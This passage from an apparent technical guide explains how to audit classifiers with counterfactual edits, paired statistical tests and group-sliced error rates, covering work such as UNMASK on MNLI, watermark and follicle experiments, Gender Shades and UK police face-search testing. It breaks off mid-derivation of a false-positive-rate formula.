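The control often has to be a different edit of about the same size. When Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, a language model changed 14.9% of its answers, but it also changed 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. Without that comparison, the 14.9% would look like strong evidence of gender bias. The size of the control matters because, on one question about treatment, the share of answers that changed rose from 6% to 14% as the share of text paraphrased rose from 5% to 60%. A paraphrase can also alter the meaning slightly, which makes the comparison too strict, so the similar rates do not prove that gender had no effect.

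### Running the test

The procedure is similar for the three kinds of data, but the likely errors differ. In a table, a program can change one column exactly, but the resulting record may contradict itself, for example by describing a 20-year-old with 15 years of employment.

| Data | Edit | Control edit | Check before scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | Add £5,000 to every income | Add £1 | No impossible or contradictory records |
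| Photographs | Add makeup | Regenerate the image without adding makeup | People see the makeup, and no change to mouth or hair |
| Text | Swap a name or gendered words | Paraphrase about as many words | Meaning, tone and spelling stay the same |

An edit that must have an effect is also a useful check, because a test that misses an obvious effect could miss a subtle one. Yang and colleagues swapped the gendered words and asked the model whether the patient was male. The smaller of their two models changed its answer 87% of the time.

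The tester then scores every input before and after the edit and keeps the two scores paired. A paired bootstrap gives a margin of error for the average change in score. A program draws pairs at random, with replacement, until it has as many as the original sample, and computes their average change. It repeats this perhaps 10,000 times, and the middle 95% of the averages form a 95% confidence interval.

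For flips, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which ignores every input whose class stayed the same. If the edit has no overall direction, each flip is like a coin toss. With b flips one way and c the other, the test computes

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level. When flips are few, one can work out the coin-toss probabilities exactly, but Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, found that version too cautious. They recommend the "mid-p" version, which subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact two-sided p-value. For seven changes one way and one the other, the exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039. In 9,595 scenarios with no real effect, the mid-p test never gave false alarms more than 5% of the time. The bootstrap is a poor substitute here. As *Lost in the Request*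 (2026) explains, it can treat a handful of flips in the same direction as a stable average.

McNemar's test would detect no effect in the ten invented faces because two predictions flipped each way. In simulations, *Instability Floors* (2026) found that the test had almost no power to detect effects whose direction alternates from case to case. The tester should therefore also compare the total number of flips with the number under the control edit. McNemar's test can make this comparison too, if the tester records for each input whether the prediction flipped under the edit and whether it flipped under the control.

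The sample has to be large because only the flips carry information. Suppose makeup flips 4% of all faces to "smiling" and 2% to "not smiling". The net effect is 0.02, with a standard error of about √(0.06/n) for n faces. For an 80% chance of detection, the effect must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes roughly 1,200 faces. If both percentages were twice as high, 600 would be enough. Someone who tests all 40 CelebA attributes at the 5% level should expect about two false alarms even if none of the attributes matters. Yang and colleagues correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which increases the number of faces needed.

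## How do edits show that a classifier relies on a spurious feature?

A feature may be correlated with a label in the training data and still have no influence on the classifier. MNLI, a standard dataset for teaching models to draw inferences, consists of pairs of sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" otherwise. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched the hypotheses for 21 negation words, including "never" and "not". About 53% of the pairs with a negation word in the hypothesis were contradictions, compared with roughly 28% of the rest, an odds ratio of 2.86.

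A classifier trained on these pairs may have learned to predict "contradiction" whenever a negation word appears, or it may have learned to compare what the two sentences mean. An edit can separate these possibilities more easily than ordinary test data, which contains the same correlation. For example, the premise "The hotel was full all summer" contradicts the hypothesis "The hotel never had any guests". Changing the hypothesis to "The hotel stood empty" removes the negation but leaves a contradiction. If the classifier becomes much less confident of a contradiction, it was relying on the negation word.

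### Finding patterns and testing them

Ravuru and Srivastava's program, UNMASK, both finds and tests the patterns. It gives a language model, GPT-4o, batches of 40 examples without their labels. GPT-4o proposes patterns that the task does not logically require and writes each one as a line of Python code that checks whether an example contains it. One rule, for instance, tests whether the premise and the hypothesis share more than two words. A second language model checks the code against its description, and GPT-4o rewrites the faulty rules. For MNLI, this produced 625 rules, of which 172 remained after the program removed duplicates and code that still failed.

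The program then runs every rule on 5,000 examples and tests whether the rule is associated with any label. It tests first on 70% of the examples, correcting for the large number of tests, and then on the other 30%. A rule passes if its odds ratio is at least 1.5 and statistically significant in both parts. After merging rules that tend to apply to the same examples, Ravuru and Srivastava kept the ten with the best combined score for strength, frequency and precision.

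Next, the program checks how the trained classifier labels examples where the pattern is present but the correct label is different, such as hypotheses that contain "not" and agree with the premise. A classifier that relies on negation will call these contradictions unusually often. All ten rules passed this check. However, the check can't prove that the classifier relies on negation, because sentences with negation may also differ in other ways that cause errors.

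The last step is the edit. GPT-4o rewrites an example so that the pattern disappears and the label stays the same. The rule itself confirms that the pattern has gone, and the second language model, which is not told the label, has to arrive at the same one. For each edit that passes, the program computes

Δp = p(y | x′) − p(y | x)

where x is the original example, x′ the edited one, and y the label that goes with the pattern. A rule counts as confirmed if the probability falls by more than three percentage points on average and a paired t-test gives a p-value below 0.01.

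Ravuru and Srivastava applied this test to BERT and RoBERTa, two language models that they had trained as classifiers on MNLI.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Edited pairs | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.49 | 106 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 50% of the shorter sentence shared | Entailment | 3.18 | 188 | Yes | Yes |
| Over 40% of all words shared | Entailment | 3.08 | 141 | Yes | Yes |
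| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.86 | 421 | Yes | Yes |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.58 | 152 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.26 | 93 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.39 | 78 | Yes | No |
| "And", "but" or "however" in the premise, "never" or "always" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.35 | 75 | Yes | No |
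| Absolute words of opposite meaning in the two sentences | Contradiction | 8.05 | 47 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.01 | 27 | No | No |

The edits confirmed nine of the ten rules for BERT and six for RoBERTa, and they confirmed the same rules in all three training runs. For BERT's nine confirmed rules, the average fall in probability ranged from about 7 to 15 points.

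The test did not detect reliance on the rule with the highest odds ratio in either classifier. Ravuru and Srivastava take this as evidence that a strong correlation does not guarantee reliance, but the test was too small to support that conclusion. Removing the pattern lowered the probability of a contradiction by 7.4 points on average, almost as much as the 7.9 points for negation words. With 27 pairs, the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the observed size. The three rules that only BERT relied on provide better evidence, since their average effects on RoBERTa were below three points.

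The size of the falls in probability is also uncertain. When several patterns occur in one example, GPT-4o removes them together, so the fall is an upper limit on the effect of each. Some edits also change the meaning. A human reviewer checked 50 accepted MNLI edits and found five that narrowed or softened the original, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A softer hypothesis should make a contradiction less likely, so even a perfect classifier would give it a lower probability. If one edit in ten lowered the probability by 50 points for this reason, the average would fall by five points even if the classifier didn't rely on the pattern. The reviewer considered the five cases borderline, which suggests a smaller effect.

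Edits can also confirm the same rule for two classifiers that follow it to very different degrees. The edits indicated that both BERT and RoBERTa relied on shared words. Ravuru and Srivastava also tested them on HANS, a set of sentence pairs in which shared words are misleading, such as "The judge thanked the lawyer" and "The lawyer thanked the judge". On pairs of this kind where the first sentence does not imply the second, BERT was right about 10% of the time and RoBERTa about 81%.

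### Film reviews and toxic comments

On two datasets of film reviews, where the task is to classify reviews as positive or negative, the program found lists of words such as "brilliant" and "terrible", with average odds ratios of about 5. Ravuru and Srivastava had enough examples to test five rules on the first dataset and eight on the second. None of the rules passed, and the average change in probability was 0.3 points on the first dataset and 0.7 on the second.

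They had expected this, because such words express the opinion that the classifier should detect. But the edits had to keep a positive review positive. Replacing "brilliant" with other praise leaves plenty of evidence that the review is positive, so the probability would hardly change even if the classifier had been using "brilliant". BERT may well use these words, but it does not depend on them when the same opinion appears in another form. The small changes also suggest that rewriting a text does not by itself lower the probability much, which makes the falls on MNLI more credible.

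CivilComments is a dataset of online comments labelled toxic or not toxic. All ten rules passed there for both classifiers, with much larger falls in probability. In one BERT run, removing religious words lowered the probability of "toxic" by 43 points, and removing the names of ethnic, religious or racial groups lowered it by 52. Mentioning a religion does not make a comment toxic, so this reliance is spurious. But a confirmed rule is not always spurious. The largest fall, 67 points, came from removing insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are relevant to toxicity.

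### True and false counterfactuals in images

It is hard to write code that detects a smile or a type of lighting, so audits of image classifiers usually search for an edit that flips the prediction and ask someone who knows the task what has changed. Hackstein and Bender (2025) distinguish two results in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*. A true counterfactual changes the real cue, so the correct label changes along with the prediction. A false counterfactual changes a spurious cue, so the prediction flips although the correct label stays the same. Both describe the classifier accurately, and "false" refers only to the new label.

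Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, give an example with celebrity portraits. They added a watermark to every portrait and made it mostly opaque on smiling faces and mostly transparent on the others. For one unsmiling face, the search produced a smile, which is a true counterfactual. For another, it left the mouth alone and made the watermark more opaque, which shows that the classifier had learned to use the watermark. ("Clever Hans" in the title was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unrelated signals.)

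Heatmaps, which mark the parts of an image that influenced the prediction, are more commonly used for this purpose than edits. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology*, which introduces a tool for editing images of cancer tissue, points out that heatmaps may reveal little about which features of those parts matter. For example, a bright patch over a mole could reflect the mole's colour, its border or the lighting. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples*, add that heatmaps can miss sensitivity to an object's size and cannot highlight something absent from the image.

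As with race in the law-school network, one true counterfactual doesn't show that a classifier ignores the watermark, because the classifier may use both the watermark and the smile. SCE, the search method that Bender and colleagues use, therefore looks for several counterfactuals per image. It blocks the changes it has already made, so each new edit must change a different feature.

### Skin lesions and ovarian follicles

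In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this approach to five dermatology classifiers. The classifiers distinguished melanomas from harmless spots that resemble them, in ordinary photographs and in magnified images of the skin. A generative model altered the images to change the predictions, and dermatologists described the differences in medical terms. Some of the changes involved features that dermatologists use, such as the pattern of pigment in the spot. Others involved the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the image, which nobody had previously reported for these classifiers. Colour balance depends on the camera and the light, but skin texture is less clearly spurious, because it may reflect sun damage, which raises the risk of melanoma.

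Conclusions drawn from edited images depend on the quality of the edits. *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals* (Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues, 2025) describes an older method that made diseased eyes look healthy by covering the lesions with unnatural blood vessels. A doctor who saw only that edit might conclude that the classifier responds to vessels. The paper's own diffusion method produced edited colour photographs of the retina that experts could not tell from real ones, but they could still identify many of the edited cross-sectional scans.

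Toxicity laboratories test whether a chemical harms the ovaries of rats by counting follicles, the structures that contain the egg cells, at different stages of growth. Bender and colleagues assembled 1,507 microscope images for a classifier that separates primordial follicles from growing ones. The correct criterion is the arrangement of the granulosa cells around the egg, but growing follicles also tend to be larger. Of the 931 primordial follicles, 776 were small, and of the 576 growing ones, 459 were large. Sorting the images by size alone would therefore classify 82% of them correctly.

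Delzer and Bender trained a classifier on these images, and it was right on 84.5% of the test set, only 2.5 percentage points above the 82% for size. When they divided the images by stage and size, accuracy in the worst of the four groups was only 48.1%. Edits also suggest that the classifier relied on size. In the example that Bender and colleagues show, the search first flipped the prediction by changing the follicle's size. After they repaired the classifier, the search flipped the prediction by changing the cells inside the follicle.

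### Can edits reveal features that nobody suspected?

The skin audit suggests that edits can reveal unsuspected features, since the dermatologists did not start with a list of candidates. UNMASK provides some further evidence. It was not given the demographic groups that the CivilComments annotators had recorded, yet its ten rules included words for six of the eight, missing only "male" and "female". A simpler method that ranked single words by their association with toxicity found only insults. UNMASK also found a rule about frequent use of "you", which matches none of the annotators' groups. Removing that pattern lowered the probability of "toxic" by about 40 points.

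But each method can find only the kinds of feature it can represent. UNMASK cannot detect a writing style or a topic unless someone can express it as a line of code. Baia and Cavallaro (2025), in *Cross-modal Counterfactual Explanations*, use ordinary words instead. Their program describes a photograph, picks out terms such as "woman" or "romantic moment", and subtracts each from the list of numbers that represents the photograph. It then checks whether a classifier still labels the photograph private. This revealed a bias towards certain themes in a widely used dataset. But the program can test only features that the description mentions, and subtracting "baby" also removes related ideas such as "one year old".

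Unsuspected spurious features are likely to exist wherever a class has few examples. Hackstein and Bender consider an irrelevant feature that is present in half of all images, independently of the class. The probability that it has the same value in all n examples of a small class is 2^(1−n), which is 1 in 128 for eight examples. Among 1,000 such independent features, about eight would have the same value throughout the class by chance. Examples of the other class help to expose these coincidences, but a very large imbalance between the classes makes training harder. No one choosing features to test in advance could predict which coincidences a dataset will contain.

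### Planted features

An auditor working with natural data cannot know which spurious features the edits have missed, but planting a known feature shows whether the edits find it. In the small-square pictures described earlier, Bender and colleagues matched the brightness of the background to the class in almost every training image. They did the same with the watermark on portraits. For Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue slides, they selected images so that cancer nearly always appeared with one hospital's staining colours.

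They tested this indirectly, by using edits from four methods to repair each classifier, as described below, and then measuring accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and spurious feature. If the edits never change the spurious feature, the repair can't correct the classifier's reliance on it.

| Planted feature | No repair | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 51.1% | 51.1% | 51.1% | 88.1% | 94.5% |
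| Watermark | 51.4% | 79.4% | 62.1% | 60.6% | 79.6% |
| Hospital colour | 55.3% | 55.3% | 48.4% | 50.8% | 78.7% |

ACE did almost as well as SCE on the watermark but achieved nothing on the background. Bender and colleagues attribute such failures partly to a preference for changes that affect few pixels, and the background fills most of the picture while the watermark occupies only one corner. An auditor who relied on ACE alone could therefore catch a classifier's reliance on the watermark but miss its reliance on the background. DiME also failed on the background, although FastDiME did not. SCE succeeded on all three datasets, but Bender and colleagues developed it themselves, and these results are little evidence of what it would miss elsewhere.

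Heatmaps did no better at finding planted features. Delzer and Bender tried SpRAy, a program that groups images with similar heatmaps so that a person can recognise the strategies a classifier uses. It worked reliably only for background brightness. On the portraits, only six of the 30 images it placed in the group of unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark belonged there. On the tissue slides, it sometimes picked out a black bar that happened to cover part of a few images. Delzer and Bender needed many attempts even though they knew what they had planted, so someone without that knowledge would probably have done worse.

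### Repair as a check on the diagnosis

If a classifier makes errors because of a spurious feature, reducing its reliance on that feature should improve accuracy where the feature points to the wrong label. In the film reviews, by contrast, Ravuru and Srivastava tried to remove BERT's reliance on the eight rules that the edits had failed to confirm, and accuracy fell only from 92.1% to 91.9%.

Counterfactual knowledge distillation, the repair procedure that Bender and colleagues used, turns the edits into training data. The program generates counterfactuals for the training images, and a teacher, ideally a human expert, decides whether the correct label has changed. If it hasn't, the program adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. For example, an unsmiling face whose watermark has been made opaque is added as "not smiling". The classifier could rely on the watermark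 because the original data contained hardly any such faces. After retraining on the enlarged set, relying on the watermark works less well.

Extra training images might improve a classifier regardless of their content, so Bender and colleagues ran two controls. In one, a diffusion model varied the images without regard to the classifier's weaknesses. On the pictures with the planted background, this raised average accuracy across the groups from 51.1% to 54.9%, compared with 94.5% for the full method. In the other, a "teacher" accepted or rejected counterfactuals at random, and the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. The benefit therefore came from the teacher's knowledge of the correct labels.

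Accuracy also rose when Bender and colleagues planted no correlation. They infer that the method had corrected other, unknown spurious features. A simpler explanation may be that the classifier learned more about the task, because its teacher in most of the experiments was a second classifier trained on additional data.

### Repair with group labels

Two older methods need no edits, but they require labels showing which examples contain the spurious feature. Each combination of class and feature forms a group, such as unsmiling faces with an opaque watermark. Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) gives more weight during training to the groups with the highest loss. Deep Feature Reweighting assumes that the network has already learned to detect the real cue but gives it too little weight in the final decision. It therefore retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers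 of examples from every group.

Ravuru and Srivastava used their confirmed rules to form the groups automatically. On CivilComments, Deep Feature Reweighting then raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as the 70.1% that earlier researchers achieved with human labels. On MNLI, the same method reduced the average response to the edits by 62%, but worst-group accuracy, with groups defined by label and negation, fell from 62% to 38%. Because a classifier can respond less to a spurious feature and still become worse at the task, a repair has to pass tests of both edit response and worst-group accuracy.

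Delzer and Bender compared these methods under difficult conditions. They also used portraits labelled by hair colour, in which the person's sex was correlated with the label "blond". Except for the follicle dataset, each dataset had 800 training images and 200 validation images for choosing between versions of a classifier. The spurious feature was present in 98% of one class and 2% of the other in the symmetric version, and in 50% and 2% in the asymmetric version. Each minority group contained eight training images. The table gives worst-group accuracy on separate test sets, most of them much larger. The first two repair methods received the true group labels.

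| Dataset | No repair | Deep Feature Reweighting | Group DRO | Counterfactual knowledge distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 1.8% | 4.8% | 50.3% | 88.3% |
| Squares, asymmetric | 12.0% | 50.0% | 58.8% | 78.0% |
| Smiling, symmetric | 7.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 51.2% |
| Smiling, asymmetric | 1.0% | 1.5% | 42.7% | 84.4% |
| Blond, symmetric | 38.2% | 35.8% | 39.4% | 52.1% |
| Blond, asymmetric | 40.6% | 41.8% | 43.0% | 67.9% |
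| Tissue slides, symmetric | 9.2% | 23.0% | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Tissue slides, asymmetric | 42.1% | 60.5% | 75.6% | 36.2% |
| Follicles | 48.1% | 70.8% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

Counterfactual knowledge distillation improved accuracy on the worst group in eight of the nine cases and was the best of the three methods in six. Another method, RR-ClArC, which penalises the network for responding to the spurious feature, beat it in four of the nine. On the asymmetric tissue slides, counterfactual knowledge distillation lowered the worst group's accuracy. Group DRO raised that group's accuracy by more than 33 points, so the diagnosis was probably right and the repair had failed. When one repair fails, that is only weak evidence against the diagnosis until someone has tried another method.

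The comparison was somewhat uneven. Sidney Bender, who co-wrote this study, helped to develop counterfactual knowledge distillation. That method's teacher was a classifier trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. Deep Feature Reweighting had to reuse images from the original training set, although its inventors recommend fresh ones. In most cases, the classifier already labelled all of those images correctly, so retraining had little to correct. Deep Feature Reweighting achieved the best result in the table on the follicles, where it had 93 images per group instead of eight and the classifier still mislabelled some of them.

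### Too few examples to choose a repair

Each repair produces many candidate classifiers, because the developer can vary the settings and stop training at different points. Delzer and Bender usually chose the candidate with the best average accuracy across the groups in the validation set. But outside the follicle data, each minority group had only two validation images, so accuracy on that group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If one candidate classifies 60% of such images correctly in general and another 80%, the worse candidate will do at least as well as the better one on two random images 54% of the time.

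High overall accuracy can hide a classifier's reliance on a spurious feature. Before any repair, the classifier for the symmetric tissue slides was right on 99% of the validation images but on only 9.2% of its worst group in the test set. For counterfactual knowledge distillation, Delzer and Bender instead chose the candidate with the highest share of true counterfactuals, which requires a teacher but no group labels. Choosing by this measure did not prevent the failure on the asymmetric slides.

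Some of Delzer and Bender's results look like luck. On the symmetric portraits with watermarks, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 4.8% with the true group labels and 40.8% with SpRAy's much less accurate ones. Delzer and Bender think the tiny validation groups are the most likely reason for such reversals. They could detect the reversals because they held back 19,400 portraits for testing, with equal numbers in every group. A hospital with only a few counterexamples would have no such test set and could not tell whether it had chosen a good repair.

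## How does slicing test data by group expose unequal error rates?

The repairs for spurious features required measuring accuracy on the worst-performing group, because overall accuracy did not reveal the problem. Auditors look for bias against people in a similar way. They divide a labelled test set by sex, age or ethnicity, run the unedited inputs through the classifier, and count the errors in each slice.

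Wachter and colleagues thought such statistics were more likely than counterfactual explanations to uncover systematic bias. They were unsure whether explaining individual decisions could make algorithms fairer. They cite a study in which relying mainly on features that people considered fair made algorithms less accurate and slightly more racially biased.

### One confusion matrix per group

A confusion matrix counts the four possible results of a yes-or-no prediction. For each group, the false positive rate is the share of people who are actually negative that the classifier labels positive, and the false negative rate is the share of people who are actually positive that it labels negative.

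Denton and colleagues, who probed a smile classifier by adding makeup to generated faces, also published its error rates on real CelebA photographs. They list rates and not counts, but the rates determine how common smiles were in each slice. If p is the base rate, the share of all predictions that are wrong is

p · FNR + (1 − p) · FPR

Solving for p gives 56% for faces labelled not male and 40% for faces labelled male. For 10,000 faces of each kind, the two matrices therefore look like this:

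| | Labelled not male | Labelled male |
|---|---|---|
| Smiling, predicted "smiling" | 5,349 | 3,562 |
| Smiling, predicted "not smiling" | 281 | 449 |
| Not smiling, predicted "smiling" | 723 | 716 |
| Not smiling, predicted "not smiling" | 3,647 | 5,273 |
| Accuracy | 90.0% | 88.4% |
| False positive rate | 16.5% | 11.9% |
| False negative rate | 5.0% | 11.2% |

The classifier's accuracy is almost the same for both groups, but its errors differ. It misses smiles more than twice as often on faces labelled male, and wrongly detects smiles about 1.4 times as often on faces labelled not male. A camera that used this classifier to take a picture when someone smiles would tend to take it too early for women and too late for men.

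The number of false positives is nearly the same in both columns. The rates differ because those errors come from 4,370 unsmiling faces labelled not male and 5,989 labelled male. Base rates also affect how reliable a positive prediction is. When the classifier predicts "smiling", it is right 88% of the time for faces labelled not male and 83% of the time for faces labelled male. Faces labelled not male therefore have both the higher false positive rate and the more reliable positive predictions.

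Slicing by makeup gives a wider gap in false positive rates, 19.0% with heavy makeup and 12.3% without. Since most people with heavy makeup in CelebA are also labelled not male, these rates alone don't show which attribute matters.

### Gender Shades

The best-known audit of this kind tested software that labels a face as male or female. For *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) collected official photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and their populations covered a wide range of skin colours. Test sets at the time included few dark-skinned women, who made up only 4.4% of the people in one US government benchmark.

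A dermatologist assigned each face to one of the six Fitzpatrick skin types, and Buolamwini and Gebru grouped types I to III as "lighter" and types IV to VI as "darker". In April and May 2017, they ran the photographs through commercial classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The table gives the error rates.

| Classifier | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
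|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

(Buolamwini and Gebru describe the error rate as the share of a classifier's predictions that were wrong. The other figures they publish fit only if it is the share of each group that the classifier got wrong.)

The results for Face++ show why it helps to slice test data by skin type and sex together. Its error rate was 16.5% for darker faces and 4.7% for lighter ones, but it made almost no errors on darker men. Nearly all of its errors on darker faces were therefore on women, which slicing by skin type alone would hide. Across the three classifiers, darker women were 21% of the people tested but accounted for 61% to 72% of the errors.

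Poor photographs could have produced the same pattern, since the African pictures tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore repeated the analysis on the 437 South Africans, whose photographs were consistent and included people of both skin groups. In this subset, Microsoft's classifier made no errors on men or lighter women but misclassified 23.8% of darker women. They did not conclude that skin colour itself was the cause, because darker skin may be correlated with face shapes or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

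The companies responded, and a follow-up audit that Raji and Buolamwini published in 2019 found much smaller gaps, especially for darker women (*Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, 2026). In the same year, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) extended the method to face recognition, which compares two photographs to decide whether they show the same person. NIST used 18.27 million images of 8.49 million people and found that for many algorithms, false positive rates differed between groups by a factor of ten or more. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reports that these gaps remained in the results of September 2026.

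### Police face searches

In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the algorithm that British police use to search custody photographs. An officer submits a picture of an unknown person, and the software returns the most similar faces that score above a threshold. If the person is not in the database, every face the software returns is a false positive.

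The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers and ran 3,914 searches against about 180,000 custody images of other people. It then added a photograph of each volunteer to the database and ran 3,513 searches to see how often the software found the right person. In the table, a "miss" means the right face was not among the top two results above the threshold.

| Group | False positives at 0.80 | Misses at 0.80 | False positives at 0.85 | Misses at 0.85 | Misses at 0.90 |
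|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 1.3% | 0.0% | 3.1% | 8.7% |
| Asian | 4.0% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| Black | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 13.1% |
| Black women | 9.9% | 0.6% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 9.9% |
| Black men | 0.4% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 17.0% |

At 0.90 there were no false positives in any group. Black people had the highest false positive rate at a low threshold and the most misses at a high one. But almost all the false positives at 0.80 involved women, while the misses at 0.90 were more common among men.

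A false positive harms someone in the database who resembles the person in the submitted picture, rather than that person, and the two are usually of the same sex and ethnicity. To estimate who would be harmed, the laboratory weighted its searches to match the mix of people arrested by police in England and Wales. Black women made up about 1% of arrests in the figures it used, but at a threshold of 0.70 they would be 9% of the wrongly returned top candidates. White men made up 69% of arrests and would be 29% of those candidates.

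The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) reports that British police forces run around 25,000 retrospective facial recognition searches a month and that trained staff check every match. It also says the government has bought a replacement algorithm with settings at which performance does not differ significantly between groups. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that inspectors found the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, and that some investigators didn't know they had to corroborate a match before acting on it.

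### Small slices

An error rate from a small slice is uncertain. The South African photographs in Gender Shades included only about 27 lighter women, and Microsoft's classifier classified them all correctly. A classifier that is wrong 10% of the time would still have a 6% chance of a perfect result on 27 faces. When a test finds no errors in n cases, a rough upper limit for the true error rate is 3/n, or 11% here.

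For larger slices, the usual 95% confidence interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. The National Physical Laboratory reports a false positive rate of 9.9% for black women with a standard error of 2.6 points, so the interval runs from about 5% to 15%. The whole interval is far above the rate for white people, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

That standard error is about twice what it would be if each search were treated as independent. The 60 black women in the study account for roughly 590 searches, and a woman who resembles someone in the database will probably cause false positives with several of her photographs. Ten photographs of one woman therefore provide much less information about the group's error rate than photographs of ten different women. An auditor who ignores this will report confidence intervals that are too narrow.

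Measuring a rare error rate takes a very large sample. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the threshold for each algorithm allows three false matches per 100,000 comparisons, so finding 100 of them takes more than three million comparisons. NIST has enough photographs for this, but few other auditors do.

### Many slices

The number of slices grows quickly as auditors combine attributes. Two sexes, three ethnic groups and four age bands make 24 groups, and the laboratory's 401 volunteers would average about 17 per group. CelebA has 39 labelled binary attributes besides smiling. Any two of them define four groups, which gives 2,964 slices, and any three give more than 73,000. Many of these slices would be empty or nearly so.

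Testing many slices also produces false alarms. The laboratory made six comparisons for each of two error rates: between the sexes, among three ethnicities, among four age bands, and between women and men within each of the three ethnicities. If 12 tests are independent and no real differences exist, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 5% level is 46%. Dividing the 5% by 12, the same correction as for sensitivity tests, lowers the p-value cut-off to about 0.004.

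The laboratory decided that it didn't need a correction and pointed out that stricter cut-offs make it easier to miss a real gap. Its main findings would still be significant after a correction, because the p-values for false positives by ethnicity, and for black women compared with black men, were below 0.001. The overall difference between women and men, with a p-value of 0.025, would not. In an audit meant to protect people, overlooking a real gap may be worse than investigating a false one, so a sensible compromise is to treat such a result as a reason to collect more data.

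### Missing and disputed group labels

Slicing test data by group requires someone to assign each person to a group. Buolamwini and Gebru used skin type rather than race because racial categories differ between countries and people within one category vary widely in appearance. They inferred sex from names, titles and photographs. They used only the labels "male" and "female" because the classifiers recognised no others, and acknowledged that this leaves out transgender people. Denton and colleagues objected to CelebA's "male" label on similar grounds. They reported error rates for it but refused to edit faces to change it, because such an edit would alter a set of conventional signs of masculinity and present them as gender.

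The National Physical Laboratory asked volunteers to state their own ethnicity. This avoids guessing, but 24 people of mixed or other ethnicity were in groups too small for separate results.

When the data doesn't include the group attribute, auditors use a proxy, a feature correlated with it. Some of the photographs in NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) were labelled with country of birth but not race. NIST used country of birth as a proxy for race and kept only 24 countries with little long-distance immigration, where country of birth is a reasonable guide to race.

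Mistaken group labels usually make a gap in error rates look smaller. Suppose the true error rates of two equally large groups are 20% and 10%, and a proxy assigns a fifth of each group to the other. The measured rates will be 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18% and 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 10% = 12%, so a gap of ten points shrinks to six. This assumes that the people with wrong labels are typical of their group. If a program guesses ethnicity from the same photographs that are difficult for the classifier, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

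### Searching for weak slices automatically

An auditor who slices test data only by sex, age and ethnicity can miss a failure that affects, say, older women in dim light. *CIFA* (2026) therefore combines demographic attributes with the visual context of the photograph to look for hidden groups on which face analysis performs poorly. It repeats the audit after an attempted repair.

The simplest search program computes the error rate for every value of every recorded attribute, keeps the slices with high error rates, and splits them by a second attribute. For images without attribute labels, a program can instead group images that the network represents in similar ways and report the groups with many errors. A person then has to work out what the images in a group have in common.

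Both kinds of search will appear to find weak slices even where there are none. If a classifier has a true error rate of 10% in each of 1,000 separate slices of 50 examples, the worst slice will typically contain about 13 errors by chance alone, an apparent error rate of 26%. The remedy is to search one half of the data and measure the chosen slice again in the other half, where a chance result will fall back to around 10%. Worst-group accuracy also tends to look worse than it is when the groups are small, for the same reason.

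### What unequal base rates do

Once an auditor has ruled out chance, a gap in error rates shows that the classifier errs more often on one group in the test data. Whether the gap also shows that the classifier is unfair depends partly on base rates.

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of positive predictions that are right. Take a group of N people with base rate p. It contains pN positives, and the classifier finds

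TP = pN(1 − FNR)

of them. Because PPV = TP/(TP + FP), the number of false positives is

FP = TP · (1 − PPV)/PPV

Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who are really negative gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

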